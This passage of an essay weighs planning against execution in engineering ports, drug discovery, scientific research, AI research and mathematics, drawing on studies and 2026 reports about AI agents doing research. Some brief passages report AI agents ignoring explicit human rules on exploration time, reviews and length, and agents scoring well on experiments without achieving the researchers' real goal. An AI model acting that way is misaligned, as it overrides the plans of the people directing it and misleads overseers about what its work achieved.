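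The example is invented, and the surgeon's improvement would be worth more at a hospital that rarely performs unnecessary surgery. Here too, the balance between planning and execution depends on the subgoal the worker is given. If it is to remove a particular patient's gallbladder, someone has already decided on surgery, and almost all the remaining value lies in execution. A worker asked to relieve the patient's pain has to consider whether to operate at all.

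Errors also differ in whether and how soon people can correct them. A pilot who planned a route through a storm can divert when she sees it on the radar, provided she has enough fuel and another airport in reach. Much of aviation's safety comes from keeping such options open, so that a poor plan causes only a delay. A surgeon can sometimes change course during an operation, but she can't put back an organ she should not have removed. Two fields could therefore have the same percentage of planning errors and suffer very different amounts of harm from them.

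### When engineering becomes planning-bound

One objection is that engineering is full of strategic choices. Somebody decides how to divide a program into parts, which language to use and what each part can rely on the others to do. Engineers call the result the architecture, and a bad one can make all later work harder. Engineer's Codex recalls a 2000 essay in which the programmer Joel Spolsky said that the browser company Netscape had made the worst strategic mistake a software company can make by deciding to rewrite its code from scratch.

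The objection is right, and the ports began with such choices. GitHub's team wanted other programs, written in six languages, to be able to run the Copilot runtime inside themselves, which was difficult with the old technology. Jovanović reports that in GitHub's own benchmarks the new runtime is 3 to 6 times as fast as the old one when it runs separately and 6 to 21 times as fast when it runs inside the other program. Much of the possible gain therefore depends on a decision about how the parts should fit together, which careful translation of the TypeScript would not have led to.

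Choices like this make routine engineering planning-bound when most of the remaining value depends on them, which is probably more common with a new product than with a port. Engineer's Codex observes that no existing program can settle how a new system should work, how it should feel to use, or whether it needs a given part, and that teams often answer these questions by trial and error.

AI is making execution easier, and so some bad choices of this kind are becoming easier to reverse. Sumner writes that until very recently the choice of language was a "one-way decision" for a project like Bun. The programmer Mitchell Hashimoto, in a comment that Willison (2026) quotes, concludes that languages used to lock a project in but increasingly don't, so Bun could now drop Rust as well. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, likewise says his port was not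 affordable before AI agents.

Suppose a poor choice of programming language costs a firm $100,000 a year in extra repairs. If three engineers at $200,000 each need a year to replace it, the firm takes six years to recover the cost, not counting the features the engineers could have built instead. At Sumner's $165,000, it takes less than two. A bad first choice still costs the firm something, but the firm no longer has to keep the language.

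The same change can make experienced planners worse, at least for a while. Many rules of good engineering, such as reusing code wherever possible, date from a time when code took much more work to write. Shopify, which makes software for online shops, is replacing the shared code behind its phone apps with separate versions for Apple and Android devices, because it now considers the better performance worth the work of maintaining both. An expert who learned the old rule might reject this option without estimating how much work it would take. Competent direction achieves most of the gain only while the director's knowledge keeps up with what the workers can do.

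Some choices remain hard to reverse even when code takes little effort to write. A company can rewrite its own program in two weeks, but it can't rewrite all the customer programs that rely on the old one's behaviour, and a flaw in how it stored its records may have destroyed information that no rewrite will recover. Earlier choices can also determine whether an easy correction is possible. Bun's team had written its tests in TypeScript, so they could check a version of Bun written in any language. If the tests had been in Zig, Sumner would have had to translate them along with the program, and an error in the translation could have hidden faults the tests were supposed to find.

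## Scientific research: choosing questions and running experiments

Scientists have nothing to copy, unlike engineers porting a program, who can run the old version to see what the new one should do. A scientist also usually has many more questions than time to answer them. If a few of those questions lead to most of the valuable discoveries, the work is planning-bound, and a laboratory that picks the wrong ones can run flawless experiments for years and produce little. In some fields, though, the work is execution-bound, because scientists have agreed for decades on what they want to know and have lacked only the means to find out.

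### What biomedical researchers choose to study

*Choosing experiments to accelerate collective discovery* (Rzhetsky, Foster and colleagues, 2015) examined how efficiently biomedical researchers pick their experiments. According to Nautilus' *Why Is Biomedical Research So Conservative?*, the team analysed more than 2 million papers and almost 300,000 patents, covering over 30,000 molecules. They counted two molecules as linked if both appeared in the same document. These molecules form about 450 million possible pairs, and researchers can test only a tiny share of them.

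The model treats science as a series of experiments that gradually uncover this network. A strategy is a rule for picking the next pair to test, such as favouring molecules that already have many known links, or pairs that are close together in the network. The model measures a strategy's efficiency by the number of experiments it needs to find a given share of the links known today, as Ball explains in *Scientists are playing it too safe when choosing topics for investigation*. A strategy that needs 1,000 experiments to find half of them is twice as efficient as one that needs 2,000.

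Researchers favoured central, well-studied molecules and their close neighbours, and this preference grew stronger over the years. Rzhetsky and colleagues tried thousands of other strategies on a supercomputer and found that caution works well while a field is new. In a mature field, the best strategies were much more efficient than the researchers' own and became bolder with time, linking more distant molecules.

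The advantage depends on the age of the field. Suppose a famous molecule and an obscure one each have 100 possible partners, of which 30 are real for the famous molecule and 10 for the obscure one. At first, tests succeed 30% of the time on the famous molecule and 10% on the obscure one, so everyone is right to study the famous one. Once researchers have published 25 of its real partners, only 5 remain among the other 75 candidates, and the success rate is below 7%. Researchers may already have tested many of those 75 without success and not published the results. Rzhetsky and colleagues found that publishing failures would also speed up discovery.

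Their measure leaves out much of what makes a discovery valuable. It counts a link that leads to a cure the same as one that leads nowhere, and it assigns no value to links that nobody has found yet or to repeating an experiment. In a companion study, three of the same researchers found that scientists were six times as likely to repeat a known link as to report a new one, according to UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds* (2015). Although some of that repetition is waste, some exposes false results.

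Yeast biologists seem to have chosen their questions rather better. *On the Growth of Scientific Knowledge* (He and Zhang, 2009) followed three decades of discoveries about how yeast genes and proteins interact, and found that researchers tended to study important subjects earlier. But researchers also preferred familiar subjects to new ones, which slowed innovation.

Scientists may have good personal reasons for caution. A young researcher needs a steady supply of papers, and papers that report new links are riskier, although they attract more citations on average. *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems* (Bergstrom, Foster and Song, 2016) models scientists who weigh the rewards of a major discovery against the projects they would have to set aside. Such self-interested choices can, but need not, spread researchers efficiently across problems.

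Part of the planning gap may come from career pressure to publish often rather than from poor judgement. A planner free of that pressure could do better without being any cleverer. Giving the experiments to AI workers wouldn't remove this part of the gap, because the person setting the subgoals would still need to publish.

### Better tests or more tests

Drug companies have become much better at execution, yet they get fewer new drugs for their money. Scannell and Bosley (2016) report in *When Quality Beats Quantity* that the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold during the 1980s and 1990s. Testing a collection of compounds against a protein has become ten times cheaper since the mid-1990s. But the inflation-adjusted cost of research and development per new drug rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010.

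Scannell and Bosley think much of the explanation is that companies have been using tests that poorly predict what a drug will do in patients. In their model, each compound has a score Y on a laboratory test and a true value R in patients. The correlation between the two is the test's predictive validity, and it has the same role as the correlation between a planner's forecasts and the true values of her plans. The company pursues compounds that score at least y, and a compound succeeds if its true value is at least r. The share of pursued compounds that succeed is

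P(Y ≥ y and R ≥ r) / P(Y ≥ y)

with Y and R both following bell curves.

Suppose 1% of all compounds would succeed, and the company pursues the best-scoring one in every 10,000. If the test has a correlation of 0.5, the formula gives a success rate of 35%. Testing ten times as many compounds and pursuing only one in every 100,000 raises the rate to 46%. Still pursuing one in every 10,000, but using a test with a correlation of 0.6, raises it from 35% to 52%.

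Scannell and Bosley found that a gain of 0.1 in correlation raises the success rate more than a tenfold increase in throughput does across much of the range they examined. They suspect that most people in drug discovery would consider such a gain in correlation small or undetectable. Throughput can matter more when a company is less selective. If it pursues one compound in every 100, testing ten times as many compounds raises its success rate from 13% to 23%, while a 0.1 gain in correlation raises it only to 19%.

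Companies can't easily make up for weak tests by using several in a row, either. In another of Scannell and Bosley's calculations, a tenth of compounds would succeed, and each test passes only the tenth with the highest scores. The tests correlate with one another as closely as they do with the true value. For 1,000 compounds, the model gives these results:

| Tests in a row | Correlation | Compounds that pass every test | Successes among them | Compounds screened per success |
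|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 100 | 69 | 14 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 47 | 30 | 33 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 22 | 14 | 70 |

A company with one excellent test finds almost five times as many successes as a company with three decent ones, and it runs fewer tests.

Choosing which test to trust is part of the plan, and running it is execution, so drug discovery is planning-bound over much of the model's range. But the model doesn't show that anyone could have chosen better tests. Scannell and Bosley suspect that once a good test has led to effective treatments for a disease, companies move on to diseases for which only poor tests exist. If so, the planners lack good options, and the planning gap is small.

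Scannell and Bosley also suspect that experienced scientists often sense how valid a test is, but give too much weight to speed, convenience or fashion. This would be a planning gap, and companies could partly close it with knowledge they already have. Both suspicions are hard to check, because nobody can run many compounds through several tests and then try them all in patients.

### Genetic evidence for a drug's target

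Researchers choose a drug's target before most of this testing. About half of drug failures are due to a lack of efficacy and a quarter to a lack of safety, according to *Translating genome-wide association studies at multiple scales*, a 2026 review. A drug may lack efficacy because the molecule is poor or because the target has little to do with the disease.

Human genetics can help researchers tell these apart before anyone makes the molecule. Some people inherit a gene variant that changes how a protein works. If they get a disease more or less often than other people, a drug that acts on the same protein may affect the disease too. Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, estimate that drug mechanisms with genetic support are 2.6 times as likely to succeed as those without it. The advantage was larger when researchers were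 more confident about which gene was responsible.

About 10% of clinical programmes end in approval. If a tenth of all programmes had genetic support, a ratio of 2.6 would mean that about 22% of those with support succeeded, compared with about 9% of the rest.

Genetic evidence can help a company choose a drug target only if it exists when the company makes the choice. Geneticists linked the target of statins to cholesterol after the drugs were already in use, and the same happened with two kinds of diabetes drug. Comparisons that include these later findings can overstate what a planner could have known. *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* adds that the earlier studies looked back at finished programmes and didn't separate out those that companies had started because of genetics.

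King, Davis and Degner (2019) found in *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?* that genetic evidence predicted later successes for diseases that a single gene can cause. They adjusted for other properties of the targets and diseases, since companies might find genetic support mostly where they already understand the biology well. Such adjustments can't remove every difference, but the result is fairly good evidence that a planner could have improved some choices in advance.

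Companies also seem to follow one another. In a newsletter, Rinesi quotes a network analysis which found that clinical trials keep returning to proteins that earlier trials targeted, or to proteins that interact with those. Rinesi points out that trials are very expensive, so this caution can make sense for each company even if it leaves much of human biology unexplored.

### AstraZeneca before and after 2011

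AstraZeneca's results can be compared before and after it changed how it chose projects. The company reviewed its small-molecule projects from 2005 to 2010 and drew up five criteria, which *Lessons learned from the fate of AstraZeneca's drug pipeline* (2014) lists as the right target, patient, tissue, safety and commercial potential. AstraZeneca began using them in 2011. The share of its drug candidates that made it through phase III, usually the last trials before approval, rose from 4% in 2005–2010 to 19% in 2012–2016, according to BioCentury's *AstraZeneca says 5R framework increased productivity* (2018).

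Choosing better projects is only one possible reason for the rise. AstraZeneca also changed how it assessed safety, selected patients and predicted how a drug would move through the body, and *Six decades of evidence* concludes that the figures don't isolate the effect of any one change. Some of these changes improved execution as much as planning.

The company's late-stage drugs had also been failing more often than the industry average, according to BioCentury's *R is for readout* (2018), so some recovery was likely anyway. Drug approvals across the industry increased from about 2012, which Scannell and Bosley attribute to better tests for certain cancers and rare diseases.

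The timing raises another doubt. A drug typically takes 10 to 15 years to go through every stage, so for drugs that finished phase III by 2016, AstraZeneca almost certainly chose the targets before it had the new criteria. Part of the gain may come from which older projects it kept or how it ran their trials.

A higher success rate also doesn't necessarily mean more or better drugs. A company that takes 100 candidates forward at 4% gets 4 drugs, and one that takes 20 forward at 19% gets about the same number for much less money. BioCentury observes that AstraZeneca's figures cover well-established targets and conventional types of drug, and suggests that novel biology would be a better test.

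### Questions that waited for instruments

In other sciences, people agreed on the question long before they could answer it. Physicists predicted gravitational waves in 1916 and detected them in 2015. They predicted the Higgs boson, a particle, in 1964 and detected it in 2012. Choosing a better question would hardly have sped up either detection, because the first needed more sensitive detectors and the second needed a more powerful accelerator.

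Biologists knew they wanted to read whole genomes, but sequencing DNA was slow and expensive. Scannell and Bosley report that sequencing has become more than a billion times faster since the 1970s. Working out a protein's structure with X-rays takes at least a thousand times fewer hours of labour than it did fifty years earlier.

Predicting a protein's structure from its sequence of amino acids was another agreed problem. Researchers held a regular competition for it, called CASP, which DeepMind's AlphaFold won in November 2020 (Brookings, 2022). Every team had the same subgoal, and the organisers could compare each prediction with a measured structure. The teams therefore differed almost entirely in execution, which included DeepMind's choice of method.

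Scientists can agree on a question that isn't a good one, and accounts of famous detections leave out the searches that found nothing. Deciding to build a large instrument is also planning, and the decision is hard to reverse. American physicists planned an accelerator in Texas called the Superconducting Super Collider. The project collapsed, and a chemical company later owned the site.

Faster sequencing and better protein structures let biologists answer the questions they had asked. Drug companies hoped this knowledge would lead to many new medicines, but Project Syndicate's *Old Methods for New Drugs* argues that it transformed the science without increasing the number of new medicines. A company can know a protein's structure without knowing whether that protein matters in a disease.

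### Discoveries that nobody planned

One objection to this emphasis on choice is that if the best discoveries are accidental, a better planner may add little. In 1928, Alexander Fleming noticed that a mould had killed the bacteria around it on one of his dishes, which led to penicillin. Scannell and Bosley think practising doctors are still a major source of new uses for drugs, even though doctors can observe only about 1,000 approved molecules.

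Still, somebody has to notice an accident and decide to pursue it. More than a decade after Fleming's observation, a team at Oxford chose to turn penicillin into a usable drug. Changing direction after a surprise is part of planning. An AI worker whose score depends only on growing bacteria would have reason to throw away the mouldy dish, much as the eye clinic's system had no reason to report the late letters. A planner who wants to benefit from accidents therefore has to ask the AI to report anomalies and leave time to follow them up.

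Doctors' chance findings also fit Scannell and Bosley's model. Doctors see very few compounds, but they see the effects in patients, where those effects matter, so they are effectively using a slow test with excellent predictive validity.

A simulation by Dubova et al. (2021) poses a more direct challenge, because its scientists developed better theories when they chose experiments at random than when they let their current theory guide them. Random choice produced varied and representative observations, whereas agents that looked for novelty collected unrepresentative ones. *Experiment Selection in Meta-Analytic Piecemeal Causal Discovery* reaches nearly the opposite result for the narrower task of working out which parts of a system cause changes in which others. For that task, choosing experiments strategically saves considerable work compared with choosing at random.

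Even if Dubova et al. are right about real science, planning still matters, because scientists could plan better by ignoring some of their own theories. Choosing experiments at random could close this planning gap, though random choice suits tests on cells much better than trials on patients.

### Could anyone have chosen better in advance?

These cases meet the three conditions for a costly planning gap to different degrees:

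| Case | Depends heavily on the plan | Someone available could plan better | Bad plans are hard to discover or change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments in a mature biomedical field | Yes | Probably | Partly, since many failures stay unpublished |
| Choice of drug target | Yes | Probably, where genetic evidence exists | Yes |
| Choice of laboratory test for drugs | Often | Unclear | Yes |
| Genome sequencing and protein structures | Little, once people agree on the question | Little sign of it | No, since researchers can check results early |
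| Large physics instruments | Yes, when deciding what to build | Unclear | Yes |

The middle column is the hardest to fill in, because it is easy to see afterwards which question was the right one. Rzhetsky and colleagues judged their strategies on a network that scientists had already uncovered. A funder could have adopted a rule such as "take more risks as the field matures" at the time, because following it requires no knowledge of the future. But the rule that performed best among thousands on one network may have done so partly by luck, and could do less well in another field.

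In *Active machine learning-driven experimentation to determine compound effects on protein patterns*, Naik et al. let an algorithm choose real experiments before anyone knew the results, and robots carried them out. The algorithm favoured experiments whose results it was least able to predict, and it did better than strategies a human might use. This is direct evidence that a machine can plan a series of experiments well, but the researchers did not compare the algorithm with working biologists, and they had already decided what the experiments were for.

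The genetic evidence gives a rough estimate of the gap for drug targets. At the success rates in the example above, ten programmes without genetic support would produce 0.9 approved drugs on average, and ten with it would produce 2.2. A planner could gain the whole difference only if enough supported targets remained and the resulting drugs were just as valuable. For some diseases, nobody knows of a supported target, so choosing an unsupported one may be the best plan available even though it will fail about nine times in ten.

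## AI research and mathematics: who chooses the direction

AI researchers often get a result within hours, and a computer can check a mathematical proof line by line, while a drug company may wait years to learn whether it chose the right target. AI systems also do an unusually large share of the execution in both fields. This makes it easier to see what people still contribute by choosing the direction.

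Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, describes how the company's employees get harder assignments as they gain experience. A new engineer might repair a broken export button. Later she gets a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down under heavy load, and designs the approach herself. The most senior people decide which problems the team should work on.

Claude has moved through similar stages. By May 2026 it was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its main codebase. On the most open-ended coding tasks, it succeeded without correction 76% of the time, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic still sees large gaps in Claude's judgement about which goals to pursue. Much of that judgement is research taste, the skill of choosing which problems and experiments are worth doing and when to give one up.

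### Fast work towards a fixed goal

Each time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. The new code has to pass the same correctness checks as the old. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

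The size of these speed-ups depends on how inefficient the starting code is, and Anthropic warns against expecting the same gain in real training runs. The comparison between models is more reliable because they all had the same task. It shows that models became far better at execution on a problem where people had already fixed the goal and the measure of success.

In another project, Claude had more to decide. Anthropic asked a team of Claude agents how well a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one, which is an open problem in AI safety. The lowest expected score was the weak supervisor's own, and the highest was what the strong model achieves after training on correct answers. Anthropic measured each method by how much of the difference it recovered:

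share recovered = (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap between the lowest and highest scores in roughly a week, and the agents recovered 97%. If those scores were 60 and 80, the researchers' method would have scored about 64.6 and the agents' method 79.4. The agents worked for 800 hours in total and used about $18,000 of computing, which most laboratories would gladly pay for such a result. Two people working full time for a week would put in about 80 hours, so the agents had perhaps ten times as long.

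People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, while the agents proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment. But the result did not transfer cleanly to the large models that Anthropic sells. The scoring rules evidently captured only part of what the researchers wanted, so better execution against the same rules might not have helped. A planner who chose a test closer to real conditions might have got a more useful method from the same agents, even if that method scored below 97%.

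### Finding a new method

AI agents have done much worse when they had to match a recent human invention. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe early results from InnovationEval, a test by the research group Epoch AI. Agents had to discover a training method as good as one in a recent paper they had never seen. That method has a model teach itself from its previous mistakes. The agents ran experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, but their best efforts achieved only 15% of the human method's gain.

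This result is compatible with the 97% because the human standard was much higher. Anthropic compared its agents with two researchers who had about a week, while Epoch compared agents with a published success. Most researchers who set out to invent a training method would probably also fall far short of the best recent one. Epoch has used only one human invention so far, and agents might do better or worse on another.

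*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, by a team centred at Princeton University, describes another kind of test, in which an agent investigates the same question as a real study. The agents ignored explicit rules about how long to explore, how often to get a review and how long the paper could be. If agents behave like this, a good human plan may fail because the agent doesn't follow it. For example, an agent that settles on its first idea overrides a researcher's planning decision that it should spend half its time exploring.

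### The next-step test

Anthropic also compared Claude's judgement with that of its own researchers. It took real sessions from early 2026 in which researchers and Claude worked on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. In each session it found a moment when the researcher took a detour that set the work back for a while. Several Claude models saw only the work before the detour and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better.

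Anthropic used 129 such moments. Claude Opus 4.5, its best model in November 2025, beat the researcher in 51% of them, and Mythos Preview did so in 64% in April 2026. As a check, Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong, and the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

Because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly, the 64% does not show that Claude chooses better than researchers do. A second researcher who was no better overall would also have improved on most of those choices.

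If two equally good researchers each pick a step independently from the same range of good and bad ones, the second does better 75% of the time when the first's step falls in the worse half of the range, and 25% of the time when it falls in the better half. Claude's 64% and 20% are slightly below these figures, but the comparison is rough because it depends on how bad the detours were. If the detours came from the worst tenth of researchers' choices, an equally good colleague would beat them 95% of the time.

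An overall comparison would also require knowing how often researchers go astray. If w is the share of moments when the researcher's step is weak, and all the other moments are like the strong ones, Claude wins in

0.64w + 0.20(1 − w)

of all moments. This is more than half only if w is above 68%, so researchers would have to go astray in over two thirds of their decisions. The threshold may be somewhat lower for Mythos Preview, because Anthropic gives the 20% for its models in general.

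Hindsight probably exaggerates both results. The judge knew the researcher's detour had gone badly, but nobody had tried Claude's suggestion, which might have gone badly too. In the strong moments, the judge knew the researcher's move had worked, and Claude's suggestion was again untested.

The test is better suited to comparing models with each other, since they all faced the same moments. The rise from 51% to 64% is about 17 more wins, probably too many to be chance. So Claude seems to be getting better at choosing next steps, though the test can't show whether it has caught up with the researchers.

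The results also suggest that a researcher could gain from asking Claude for a second opinion. If she could always recognise the better step, she would choose Claude's over her own about a fifth of the time when hers was strong and nearly two thirds of the time when it was weak. But the judge who compared the steps knew how the session ended, and the researcher would not.

### Judging ideas before anyone tries them

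Research taste also includes choosing a whole project, and there the evidence favours people more, although much of it comes from older models. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, which covered 19 human ideas and 24 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, execution changed the average ratings by these amounts on a ten-point scale:

| | Human ideas | AI ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −0.01 | −1.05 |
| Excitement | +0.08 | −1.76 |
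| Effectiveness | −0.05 | −1.88 |
| Overall | −0.63 | −1.98 |

Poor execution is unlikely to explain the larger fall. Reviewers judged that both groups followed their assigned ideas about equally faithfully and wrote equally good code. The researchers with human ideas did spend more time on them, an average of 113 hours compared with 94, which may have helped a little.

The AI ideas that excited reviewers most beforehand tended to excite them less afterwards. Someone who picked the most exciting idea from the AI's list would therefore probably have done worse on that measure than someone who picked at random. With only 24 AI ideas, this pattern may be partly luck, but it's a bad sign for arrangements in which AI systems propose plans and people choose among them.

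AI models have not been good at predicting which ideas will succeed, either. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5.1 read short descriptions of 38 papers from early 2024 about improving language models with reinforcement learning. The descriptions left out the results, and the models repeatedly chose which of two projects seemed more promising. The rankings based on these choices were poor predictors of how quickly the papers gained citations over their first 15 months. When Gemini read each paper's whole introduction and methods, which often hint at the results, its ranking had a correlation of 0.525 with the ranking by citation speed.

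This test may understate the models' taste, because a short description can leave out the detail that made a method work. Citations also depend on timing and who wrote the paper, and human experts might have predicted them just as badly.

Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, studied the range of research ideas, not their quality. For each of 11,683 published papers in machine learning and the natural sciences, they identified four to eight earlier studies it seemed to build on. Nine AI models then read the titles and abstracts of these studies and proposed a new project. One of the nine, GPT-5.4-mini, also classified every human and AI idea by the kind of gap it addressed and method it used.

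AI ideas were much more often about connecting existing research. The need to link separate research areas motivated 12% of human ideas and 47–64% of AI ideas, depending on the model. Combining or unifying existing approaches was the main method in 5% of human ideas and 23–39% of AI ideas. Human researchers more often explained or measured something, or built a tool.

To measure the whole difference, Chen and colleagues used total variation distance,

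½ Σ |P(c) − Q(c)|

where P(c) and Q(c) are the shares of AI and human ideas in category c. For the kind of gap, the closest model was Gemini 3.1 Pro, with a distance of 0.35. Over a third of its ideas would have had to change category to match the human pattern.

The task may have caused some of this difference. The models were prompted to look for gaps across a handful of papers, which makes them more likely to connect those papers. The human ideas had also all become published papers, often in leading venues, so the comparison leaves out ideas that the researchers considered and dropped.

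A narrow range of ideas can limit results even if each idea looks sensible. Claude Sonnet 4.6's ideas were about as specific as the human ones, so a reader who judged them one at a time might notice nothing wrong. But trying several plans and keeping the best works less well when the plans are similar. If the values of six plans have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, the best is only 0.90 standard deviations better than the average plan, compared with 1.27 if they were uncorrelated. A laboratory that runs whatever its agents propose may therefore gain less from its many trials than it would expect from their number.

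### Does the choice of problem matter most?

CSET's *When AI Builds AI* describes two views of AI research automation that experts discussed at a workshop in July 2025. Some observers see the growing use of AI at leading companies as evidence that full automation is on the way, while others see AI as a mundane extension of the software researchers already use. They disagree partly about what limits research once AI can handle execution.

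Anthropic considers the objection that Claude is a capable assistant but could not drive AI progress by itself, because people still do the most important part, choosing the problems. Anthropic replies that paradigm-shifting ideas, such as the Transformer design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. Between them, researchers mostly make something larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude is good at all of this. Anthropic concludes that large-scale progress mostly depends on how fast researchers can run experiments and how many they can run at once.

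Anthropic adds that research would speed up even if Claude never acquired good taste, because each person could direct much more work. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 of its research staff was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

The reply is reasonable, but judgement could still matter a lot even if much of the work is incremental. Someone has to decide which fault to fix next and which of many small changes is worth an expensive test. If those choices determine how much researchers learn from each experiment, incremental research can be planning-bound too.

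Suppose a laboratory's researchers have 200 ideas, and a tenth of them would improve the next model. The engineers can prepare 10 experiments a month, and there are enough computer chips to run 20. If the laboratory picks ideas at random, it finds one improvement a month on average. With AI agents preparing the experiments, it can run 20 a month and find two improvements, but all the chips are then in use, so faster programming won't help any further. A planner whose choices succeed a fifth of the time would raise the average to four.

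More experiments can bring more progress, as Anthropic says, even if the choice of experiments comes to matter most, as the objectors say. Which view describes a laboratory better depends on whether it runs out of prepared experiments or computing capacity first. If experiments are small, the laboratory may be able to test every idea, and good taste in choosing them adds little. It can't test every idea if each one needs a large training run.

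People at Anthropic already report more ideas, tools and projects than they can pursue. Other scientists seem to have the same problem. In a survey of over 600 scientists reported in *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), respondents said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, but their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. They also had to check a substantial amount of AI output. A backlog makes it more valuable to know which hypothesis to test next, though hiring more people to run tests would shorten it.

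### What happened to the pace at Google

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) raises the concern that existing tests of AI systems may tell us little about how research actually changes. Google's own pace of progress is therefore useful evidence. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's October safety report on one of its models, concludes that AI research and development had not significantly accelerated end to end. Parts of the work were becoming automated, but people remained involved.

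*Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026) reports that AI was writing most of Google DeepMind's production code, yet the laboratory's internal index of AI capability kept rising at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and more investment in the organisation.

The finding fits the view that choosing problems matters most. If AI had automated execution while people still decided slowly what to try, Amdahl's law would limit the total gain. But people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, so AI had not fully taken over execution. These people may have been correcting faults in the code rather than choosing a direction.

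One would also expect Google's result if the supply of chips limited progress, since faster programmers don't make a training run finish sooner. The result also fits Anthropic's reply that progress depends on tools and resources. A steady rate doesn't prove that AI made no difference, because progress might have slowed without AI's help if improvements are getting harder to find.

Anthropic's fourfold gain in output is consistent with Google's steady progress because Anthropic asked how much each person produces, while Google measured how quickly its models were improving. A researcher who tests four times as many weak ideas produces more but may not discover much more.

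By November, Google DeepMind's leadership sounded more optimistic. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), Koray Kavukcuoglu, its chief, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. Here the term means that AI systems help scientists design, train and debug their successors. AI may have started to help more since the October report, but a system can also contribute a great deal to each new model without making the models improve faster than before. More frequent releases do not prove faster progress either, because a company can release smaller improvements more often.

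Google DeepMind is also letting AI agents choose some of the direction of its research. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute*, reports that the agents now have a share of the computing budget and decide which experiments to run for the next Gemini model. People can still see the agents' reasoning, and Kavukcuoglu says that full recursive self-improvement is far away. The laboratory has not disclosed the size of the agents' share.

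Google could test the planning gap here by giving human researchers and agents equal computing budgets, having the same agents carry out all the experiments, and comparing how much each side's choices improved the model. If the agents' choices improved it more, the planning gap would be above zero, and keeping people in charge of those choices would slow the research.

### Two results in mathematics

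A well-known open problem in mathematics leaves little doubt about the goal. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, was already one of the most famous problems in the field, so it took little research taste in 2026 to see that a proof would matter. The hard part of planning was choosing a strategy, because a mathematician can spend years on an approach that doesn't work.

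Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof in November 2026 that he had found with Claude. He says he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). So a person chose at least the early strategy, and Claude's share of the work grew later.

The minimum spanning tree problem, which is less famous, is to find the cheapest set of links that connects a set of places, given the cost of each possible link. Computer scientists had wanted for decades to find a method that makes no random choices and whose running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted one three days after the Riemann proof. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson quotes their explanation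 that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" and that the three of them verified, simplified and clarified the result.

In both cases, people had chosen the problem long before, but they contributed different amounts to the strategy:

| Result | Problem | Strategy | Later work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | Known since 1859 | Alpöge guided it at first | Claude, increasingly |
| Minimum spanning trees | Open for decades | AI supplied the main ideas | People verified and simplified |

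These two results don't show that the Riemann hypothesis needed human guidance. Claude might have found a proof without Alpöge, perhaps later or by another route, and nobody can rerun the discovery to find out. The answer is clearer for the spanning tree problem, where AI supplied the main ideas with very little human help. If Khanna and colleagues had insisted on choosing every intermediate step themselves, they might never have asked for the steps that worked.

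A mathematician can still set a subgoal, but it can be as large as "prove this theorem". If the AI writes its proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step, she can check the result without understanding the strategy. The Lean community certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a day. Computer verification makes large subgoals safer in mathematics than in AI research, where agents can score well on an experiment without achieving what the researchers wanted. The mathematician must still make sure that the Lean statement matches the theorem she meant.

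A mathematician can't use Lean to find out whether an unfinished strategy will succeed. A bad strategy can therefore still take a long time to rule out, although an AI system can pursue several at once.

### When a proof is not the goal

The choice of problem matters more if mathematicians want something other than solved problems. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao and colleagues, 2026). They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark. They said the real goal is understanding, and solving these problems is only a proxy for it.

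The proof of the Riemann hypothesis two months later shows how much these goals can differ. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines of Lean to 76,000. At 50 lines a page, that is a reduction from 348,000 pages to about 1,500. Both versions establish that the hypothesis is true, but a mathematician has some chance of reading 1,500 pages and learning why. If the value of the work lies in understanding, much of that value was still missing when the first version passed the computer check.

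The same standard changes how we judge the people's contribution to the spanning tree result. They added little to the discovery, but by simplifying and clarifying it they may have helped other computer scientists learn much more from it. They could also ask an AI system to simplify it, as Anthropic did, if someone thinks to make that a subgoal.

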